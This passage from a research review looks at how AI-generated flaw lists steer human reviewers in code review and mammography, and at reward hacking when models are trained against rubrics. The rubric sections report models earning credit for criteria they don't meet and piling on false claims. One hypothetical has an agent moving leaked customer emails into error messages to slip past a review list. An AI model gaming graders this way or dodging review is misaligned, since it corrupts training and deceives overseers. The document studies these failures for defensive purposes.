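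Unlike a checklist, an AI-written list of problems points the reviewer to particular lines. A checklist question about database queries makes the programmer reviewing the invoice export search the whole change for queries. An AI comment that the query on line 88 doesn't check the user's company sends the programmer straight to that line. The comment also suggests that the AI has already checked the other lines, so the programmer may feel the search is finished before starting it. In this section, a flaw is listed if the AI reported it and unlisted if it didn't.

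### Starting from an AI's code review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in Java and Python versions of six small projects. In a third of the reviews, developers started from scratch. In another third, they received a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the rest, they received a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it was generated automatically.

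| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Staged review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review developers received (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

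On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues ChatGPT reported. Their reviews became longer, but they found no more of the planted issues than developers without help. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so the developers added very few themselves.

A rough calculation suggests that developers given ChatGPT's list found few of the planted issues it missed. If they kept every planted issue on the list, they found only about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or one unlisted issue in seven. If they kept 89 percent of the planted issues on the list, they found about one unlisted issue in five. Developers without an AI review found half of all planted issues. The apparent loss is large but uncertain, because the calculation mixes an average with a median and the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. The researchers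 didn't report a separate detection rate for those issues.

The study was also small. By a rough calculation, if developers find half of the planted issues without help, the data are compatible with their finding anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with ChatGPT's review.

The average review covered about as many lines in each condition, but developers who received the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines, which is a different kind of narrowing. A team that assigns two people to a change may therefore gain less from the second person if both start from the same list. However, the developers may have read other lines and found nothing to say about them.

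Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review helped developers report more minor issues but not more serious ones. They didn't publish a detection rate for each level of severity. Instead, two outside developers rated issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted issues averaged 2.2. ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6, only slightly below the 1.8 average for extra issues that people found without help. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, including one that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

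The AI reviews didn't save time either. Developers took longer with them on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Even when the review was complete and correct, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Mammography provides better evidence on flaws missing from the list. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Biopsies and later screenings show who had cancer, so researchers can calculate how often readers detected cancers the software marked and, separately, cancers it missed.

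The best measurement comes from *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a reanalysis of a British trial in which 50 readers examined the same mammograms with and without marks from detection software. The trial had found no overall effect, which might have meant that readers ignored the marks. Alberdi and colleagues used the paper forms on which readers had noted each suspicious spot to examine 82 signs of cancer in 45 of the cases. The software had correctly marked 48 of those signs.

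With the software, readers noted the signs it marked 1.6 percentage points more often and the signs it didn't mark 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, but the overall rate fell by only one point, which could be chance, so the overall result hid both effects. The marks helped less accurate readers most, while the most accurate 10 to 20 percent may have done worse with them.

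An earlier experiment by the same group found a much larger loss. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, used 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers. Twenty readers saw the software's output and 19 others didn't.

| Share of cancers recalled | Without the software | With the software |
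|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10 cancers) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| No marks at all (9) | 46% | 21% |

The software probably didn't cause the whole difference. The researchers added the group without it only after seeing how badly the first group had done, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Readers with the software also recalled nine points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which it should have helped them find. That gap could be chance, or these readers could have been weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone. In the latter case, the software would account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on cancers without marks and about four of the 13 lost on wrongly marked ones.

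These readers had also used the software in the British trial, where it missed about 30 percent of cancers. Nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. The 2008 analysis compared each reader with themselves on a more ordinary set of cases, so its smaller estimate is more reliable.

Taplin and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of 19 radiologists, who were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible abnormality when the software left it unmarked than when they worked without the software. Their overall detection rate was 63.2 percent without the software's marks and 62 percent with them, according to Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*.

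Software marks on medical images could lead readers to miss unmarked problems in at least two ways. Readers may search less outside the marked areas, as participants did in an eye-tracking study by Drew and colleagues, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*. Or they may notice a doubtful spot and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. They could do this even if they don't trust the marks much. In a study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks. But when software marks about two spots on a typical case, most of them harmless, a case with no marks can look especially safe.

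Marks can still raise the total number of cancers found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists detected cancer in 42 percent of readings with marks and 32 percent without, although the software had marked only about half of the cancers. They also recalled healthy women more often, in 24 percent of readings with marks and 17 percent without, so some of the extra detections may have come from a greater willingness to recall anyone.

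### People working with OpenAI's critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported clearer benefits in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked paid workers to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of longer texts. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead. For example, one summary had soldiers coming for a girl's mother, when in the story they came for her father. Half of the workers also saw up to eight criticisms by an AI critic and could adopt any of them with a click.

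Workers with the critic found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted workers' criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent for unassisted workers, so the assisted workers weren't simply accepting bad criticisms.

But most of the faults the assisted workers reported came from the critic. Across all the summaries, they reported about 50 percent more faults than unassisted workers, and they adopted about as many from the critic as the unassisted workers reported in total. They therefore wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own as unassisted workers did. They may have searched less, or the critic may have already written down what they would have found.

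Saunders and colleagues didn't separately score the flaws that the critic missed. Their closest measure is the number of valid "novel" criticisms, which apparently means those that didn't concern the planted flaw. Workers found 0.24 of these per summary with the critic and 0.18 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the novel criticisms probably came from the critic, so this result can't rule out that the critic narrowed the workers' search.

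In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed such code, either alone or starting from a form filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Those given the comments often deleted some but less often added their own.

Other contractors judged the reviews people wrote with CriticGPT's help more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. People seem to have contributed mainly by removing these from CriticGPT's reviews, not by finding bugs it had missed.

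A review counted as comprehensive if it included every clear and severe problem. In principle this covers unlisted flaws, but only if the rater knows about them. The raters saw a description of one or more known bugs. Nobody reported how often contractors found bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how good the critic was compared with the people using it. Tufano's developers found half of the planted issues on their own, and ChatGPT found 42 percent, so it had little to add. Saunders's workers found only 27 percent of the planted flaws alone, which left much more room for a critic to help.

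A good AI critic can also raise the total number of flaws found while narrowing the reviewers' own search. Suppose reviewers find half of all flaws on their own and the critic finds 90 percent. If they accept its whole list and then find just 10 percent of the rest, the total rises from 50 to 91 percent, even though their detection rate for unlisted flaws has fallen from 50 to 10 percent. Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4 was, so using them should now raise the total more often, but people are most needed to find the flaws that the AI misses.

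The accuracy of a computer's marks may also affect how much people overlook. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the share of abnormalities marked and the number of false marks per image. Accurate marks improved radiologists' performance, but less accurate ones made them miss more in unmarked areas. Poor marking may therefore leave more abnormalities unmarked and also make radiologists worse at finding them. False marks could make radiologists miss more by using up their attention.

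Differences in time don't explain much. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told workers to be thorough, yet workers spent a little over six minutes per summary with or without eight criticisms. In an earlier test, workers reported an average of 0.74 faults with no criticisms, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and spent about the same time in each condition. In Tufano's study, developers given AI reviews took longer on average than developers without them.

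The kind of answer reviewers must give may matter more. Saunders's workers had to list as many faults as possible, so a doubtful fault was still worth reporting. A mammogram reader has to make one decision about a patient, and the absence of a mark is a reason not to recall her. A programmer who must approve or reject an AI agent's change is in a similar position.

### Looking before seeing the list

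Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves first and use the AI's review as a further check. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires radiologists to interpret mammograms before they see the software's marks.

But telling reviewers to look first may not be enough. Readers in both of Alberdi's studies were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output, and they still did worse on cancers it hadn't marked. They recorded only one final decision, so they could drop a suspicion after seeing no mark beside it. Requiring reviewers to write down their findings before they see the list would at least record what they had noticed.

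CriticGPT provides some evidence for using an AI critic after a human review. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". In 24 percent of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critic, second reviewers did so 6 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

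In another design, the software shows its findings only where the reader asks for them. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested this with four radiologists and five other readers on 120 cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. Average sensitivity rose from 25.1 to 34.8 percent, with no significant increase in reading time. This design prevents the software from drawing readers away from the rest of the image, but also from alerting them to a spot they never noticed. A reader who asks about a real cancer and gets no result may still be falsely reassured.

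Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, built a similar choice into a code review tool, partly in response to Tufano's findings. Ten developers at a Swedish company each reviewed one change with an AI summary and possible problems shown at the start, and another with an assistant that only answered questions. They generally preferred to see the AI's findings first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers didn't measure how many bugs the developers found. Developers are least able to judge what the AI has left out when the code is unfamiliar, so seeing its findings first may be more likely to narrow their search, even though they prefer it.

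Designers of newer code review tools are moving toward marks like those that software places on mammograms. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, designed with developers, that labels each line and file of an AI agent's changes by risk. Of 43 people surveyed, 63 percent expected it to reduce the effort of reviewing. The researchers didn't test how well developers found bugs with the tool, so it is unknown whether they would miss more in lines labeled low-risk.

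Developers may also be less accepting of AI comments in everyday work than in Tufano's experiment. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53 percent of developers reported AI comments that were too long or complex, and 39 percent reported too many comments. Developers who skip the comments avoid being steered by them but also miss the correct ones.

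## What happens when an AI model is trained against the list?

A model trained against a rubric gets better at what the rubric lists but can get worse at what it leaves out. AI judges that use the rubric may then prefer the trained model's answers, while judges without it prefer the model's answers from before training. Even so, a rubric often guides training better than a single overall score.

A reviewer who misses an unlisted flaw leaves it as it was, but reward hacking during training can make the flaw more common.

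### How a rubric becomes a score

In mathematics, a program can often check a model's answer, and developers can train the model on the result. Most questions have no such check, so developers use an AI judge to score the answers, often against a rubric written for each question.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild sunburn. The judge says whether each answer meets three criteria, which have different weights.

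| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the skin | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends drinking water | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃),

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

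The long answer explains when to see a doctor, but it also tells the user to rub butter into the burn, which is bad advice. It still gets full marks because no criterion mentions butter.

Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, often 16, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. If the other answers to the sunburn question score 0.8, the model learns to write more like the long one, including its advice about butter. A rubric can also penalize errors, but somebody would have to anticipate the butter advice when writing it.

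### The case for rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. An AI wrote a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average for each question, and GPT-4o-mini used it to judge the answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and 7 percent higher on a multiple-choice science test.

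Part of that gain came from extra information. The AI that wrote the rubrics saw a reference answer to each question, while the judge giving overall ratings did not. A further experiment by the same team separates the effect of this information from the effect of using rubrics.

| HealthBench score after training on | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
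| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric therefore added about eight points without reference answers and four with them.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had an AI write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. They compared training on checklist scores with training on an overall score from the same judge and on scores from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. On one test, the share of tasks in which the model met every constraint rose from 71.4 to 75.3 percent with checklists and fell to 70.3 percent with overall scores. But on another test, a reward model did much better than the checklists.

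One example suggests why a checklist can help. Without one, the judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of several languages. When it had to check whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

### Judges that credit unmet criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this training goes wrong. The judge may give an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. A better judge can correct the first problem but may not help with the second.

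The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models graded the answers against the same rubrics. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

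With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, treating something implied as stated, and accepting material on roughly the right topic.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested AI judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82 percent of the cases where it had credited it before the deletion. The figure for the newer GPT-5.4-mini was 70 percent. GPT-5.5 may not have deleted everything relevant, but the result fits the earlier finding that AI judges often fail to notice when facts are missing from medical notes. A model trained by such a judge can earn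 credit for generic remarks.

### Rubrics that leave flaws out

Even training with the strong judge didn't prevent the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model's answers from before and after that training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

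The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model met more of the criteria for including something, but slightly fewer of those for avoiding something.

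Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the model's answer to a question met more of the "presence" criteria, it tended to contain more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false did not tend to be larger. This suggests that the model was adding material, some of it wrong, rather than becoming less accurate per claim.

This explanation is based on correlations. Nobody rebalanced the rubrics and retrained the model to see whether the problem went away. The researchers also trained the model only once in each setting and tested larger models only for the problem of lenient judges.

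The "rubric-free" judges also had a partial rubric. They were told to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The second instruction is reasonable, but it favors the original model, so judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original less often. The panel agreed fairly well with medical and science experts who had labeled answers criterion by criterion, but this doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences.

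The preference for the original model was also weaker on HealthBench questions. Leaving out ties, the rubric-free judges chose the original in 57 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent on the main set. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5 percent of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. But that balance can't explain the rubric-free verdicts, because the model didn't train on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them.

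The HealthBench results also weaken part of the case for rubrics. The trained model's official, rubric-based score rose from 21 to 32 percent, even though rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly worse overall than the original model's. The large HealthBench gain that Gunjal and colleagues found may therefore overstate how much their model improved. This problem doesn't affect their gain on the multiple-choice test, or the gains that Viswanathan and colleagues found on two tests that compare whole answers.

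A stronger judge still reduces the decline. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, but it is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's score may keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a stronger judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. But the panel was using the rubric, so the test may not detect harm from flaws the rubric omits.

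Another remedy is to keep changing which criteria count, a little like rotating a reviewer's checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric from the score at every training step. They reasoned that a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, would then raise the score only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. To measure quality, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to other questions, using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

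The table shows average scores late in training for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Removing half of the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could recognize the peak might do just as well by stopping training there.

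The evidence that removing criteria helps is better for science than for medicine. In science, it helped at all three model sizes and both removal rates. In medicine, the largest gain was three points, for a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 26.2 percent with half of the criteria removed and 23.2 percent with the full rubric. But when the team repeated the run with half removed, the model scored only 23.1 percent. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, as could the slight loss the team found when it removed 60 percent of the criteria.

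Near-duplicate criteria can undermine this method. If two criteria cover almost the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. Removing such criteria together raised the science scores by another 1.5 to 2.2 points.

Developers can also revise the rubric as the model changes. In Fan and Yoon's system, training pauses periodically while an AI uses the model's recent answers to find and rewrite loosely worded criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that the model no longer gets credit for a vague remark about regional differences. The system also gives more weight to the kinds of requirement the model keeps failing.

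Compared with ordinary rubric training, the system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20.4 points, depending on the model. It raised scores on the hardest HealthBench questions by about three points. These gains come from the whole system, which also makes the judge check that the required content is present and supported, so it is unclear how much the rubric revisions contributed. The revisions must preserve the original requirements, so they can make it harder to get undeserved credit for a listed item, but they don't add checks for flaws the rubric never covered.

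In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for those gaps before training begins. An AI attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, which is all the rubric checks, but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another AI revises the rubric, and the system verifies that the bad answer now loses marks. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

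The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers with an average accuracy of 77.1 percent across nine tests, compared with 70.1 percent for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely grew. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent.

The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons of trained models. The gains were often small, and the researchers didn't track whether quality fell late in training, as it had in the dropout experiments. The method can repair only defects that its attacker finds and its judge recognizes.

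### One general principle instead of a list

A developer could avoid gaps in a list by replacing it with a general principle. Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) by training models on a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The largest models became mostly harmless assistants and expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

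A general principle also has gaps, because the model has to interpret "good for humanity." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model will rely on its training data for this, which could bias it toward views common in that data. Developers might not notice the bias until people are using the model. Specific principles are easier to inspect, but a model may not follow them. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

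Much of the later research has moved toward more specific criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe methods ranging from fixed constitutions to rubrics for each prompt and rubrics that change during training. They regard reward hacking as a form of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one rubric instead of the quality the rubric is meant to measure.

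In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than rubrics written for each question. But some of the better methods combine specific criteria with a general judgment. Viswanathan and colleagues found in early tests that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added one general item to every checklist. It asked whether the response addressed the request directly and suited the context.

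Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the specific criteria but gave a single overall rating, instead of adding up weighted points. They suggest that fixed weights are brittle. Another possible reason is that a judge giving an overall rating can mark an answer down for a flaw the rubric doesn't mention, such as advice to put butter on a sunburn.

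## When does a list raise the total number of flaws found?

A list raises the total number of flaws found when the flaws it names make up a large enough share of all the flaws present. The share needed depends on how much the list improves detection of listed flaws and how much it reduces detection of unlisted ones. With several reviewers, it also matters whether they miss the same flaws, as AI reviewers often do.

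### The break-even share

Let *q* be the share of flaws that are on the list. Suppose the list raises the detection rate for listed flaws by *g* percentage points and lowers it for unlisted flaws by *l* points. The overall detection rate then changes by

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*,

which is positive when

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If the list doesn't hinder the search for unlisted flaws, *l* is zero and any list that helps reviewers find the listed ones raises the total. If the gain and the loss are equal, the list raises the total only when it names more than half of the flaws.

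In an invented example, a reviewer without a list finds 50 percent of flaws of every kind. With the list, the same reviewer finds 80 percent of listed flaws and 30 percent of unlisted ones. The gain is 30 points on listed flaws and the loss is 20 points on unlisted ones, so the break-even share of listed flaws is 20/(20 + 30), or 40 percent. If 40 of 100 flaws are on the list, the reviewer finds 32 of those and 18 of the other 60, a total of 50, the same as without the list.

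The formula also fits the 2008 mammogram reanalysis by Alberdi and colleagues. Readers gained 1.6 points on the signs of cancer that the software marked and lost 4.7 on the others, so the software would have had to mark about 75 percent of the signs for them to break even. It marked 59 percent, and the overall rate fell slightly.

Nobody knows *q* outside experiments. Experimenters who plant errors choose it themselves, perhaps without meaning to. Litvak, for example, spread planted errors evenly over many categories, and points out that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Litvak suggests estimating this from what a good AI reviewer finds. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of planted errors of some type, real papers probably contain ten times as many errors of that type as it reports. This method fails for types that no system catches, and those types are also unlikely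 to be on anyone's list.

Flaws also differ in how much harm they do, so *q* should be the listed flaws' share of the total harm rather than of the number of flaws. Suppose a list names four of 20 flaws. By number, *q* is 20 percent, and the list in the invented example isn't worth using. But if each listed flaw does six times as much harm as an unlisted one, the listed flaws account for 24 of 40 units of harm. That makes *q* 60 percent, and the list is worth using, provided it affects the detection of serious and minor flaws equally. The formula leaves out time and false alarms, either of which could change the answer in a close case.

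### Two reviewers, with and without the list

A team with two reviewers can give the list to both, to neither or to only one. If only one has the list and they work independently, the chance that both miss an unlisted flaw is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent, so the pair finds 65 percent of unlisted flaws. The table continues the invented example, with half of the flaws on the list.

| | Listed flaws found | Unlisted flaws found | All flaws found |
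|---|---|---|---|
| Both without the list | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both with the list | 96% | 51% | 73.5% |
| One with, one without | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

A single reviewer finds 55 percent of all flaws with this list and 50 percent without it, but two reviewers find fewer flaws with the list than without it. The first reviewer using the list misses only a fifth of the listed flaws but 70 percent of the unlisted ones. Most of the remaining flaws are therefore unlisted, and the second reviewer, using the same list, is also bad at finding those.

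For other values of *q*, two reviewers without the list find 75 percent of the flaws, two with it find 51 + 45*q* percent, and one of each finds 65 + 25*q* percent. The mixed pair finds the most when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.7. Below that range, neither reviewer should have the list, and above it, both should.

Even within the range, the mixed pair leads by at most about three points. Its bigger advantage is that it does reasonably well when the team has misjudged *q*. It never falls more than ten points behind the best pair, whereas two reviewers with the list can fall 24 points behind and two without it 21.

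### When the author knows the list

An author who knows what is on the list can respond by fixing the listed flaws or by replacing them with flaws that aren't listed. Suppose a code change would have 20 flaws, ten of them listed, and a reviewer misses nine on average with the list and ten without it.

If the author uses the list to fix eight flaws before the review, 12 remain and the reviewer with the list misses about seven. The detection rate falls from 55 to 38 percent, even though the list has reduced the number of flaws that get through.

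If the author instead replaces the eight listed flaws with unlisted ones, the reviewer with the list misses 13. An agent leaking customers' email addresses, for instance, could put them in an error message if the list mentioned only log files. A reviewer without the list still misses ten. With two reviewers, the number missed rises from 5.3 to 8.9 if both have the list, rises from 4.5 to 6.5 if only one does, and stays at five if neither does.

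Flaws can shift to kinds that a list doesn't cover, even without any plan to evade it. For example, when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against medical rubrics, false claims in its answers increased.

### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

All of these figures for pairs assume that the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer without the list finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still finds 50 percent overall, but two together find 59 percent instead of 75, because they mostly find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

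More generally, if two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the flaws and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

A correlation of zero gives the independent case. With a correlation of one, the second reviewer adds nothing.

AI models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

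Panels of AI judges therefore provide much less evidence than their size suggests. A common way to measure this is the effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges choosing the better of two answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put the effective size of a 32-judge panel at about two votes.

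More accurate judges still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models in the study, judges from different companies were about as alike as judges from the same company. If two reviewers each found half of the flaws and their misses were this strongly correlated, together they would find 61 percent.

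Adding five weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main test, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong judges. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also reasonably accurate.

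Judges that work differently may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They gave three ordinary AI judges the questions behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The judges repeated Jev's error in 96 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to another judge improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

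All the judges had read the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria left out, but they call this explanation exploratory. If they are right, gaps in the shared list caused some of the shared errors.

### Do AI reviewers also overlook the same flaws?

Those judges answered set questions, whereas a reviewer has to find the flaw first. Misses in open searches seem to be correlated too, but different models together still find more flaws than one. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran six models in the same reviewing system. The best model found 71.6 percent of the errors, the second-best found 68.1 percent, and all six together found 83.3 percent. If their misses had been independent, the best two would have found 91 percent and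 all six more than 99 percent. By the same calculation, the 11 systems in Litvak's test should have found practically all of the 100 planted errors, but they missed seven.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent, but this was not significantly more than the stronger outside model, GPT-5.4, found in two reviews. The improvement may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews are also incomplete, and Song left out one run after failing to confirm where its text came from.

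Giving two reviewers different instructions may reduce the number of flaws they both miss more than using different models would, at least when the problem is which findings a model reports. In Shin's experiment, for example, models left emergencies out of nodule reports. Giving one reviewer the list and the other an open request could prevent this kind of shared omission, but it won't help with a flaw that neither can recognize. People can also divide the work by role, as in perspective-based reading.

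### Chance and bias in peer review

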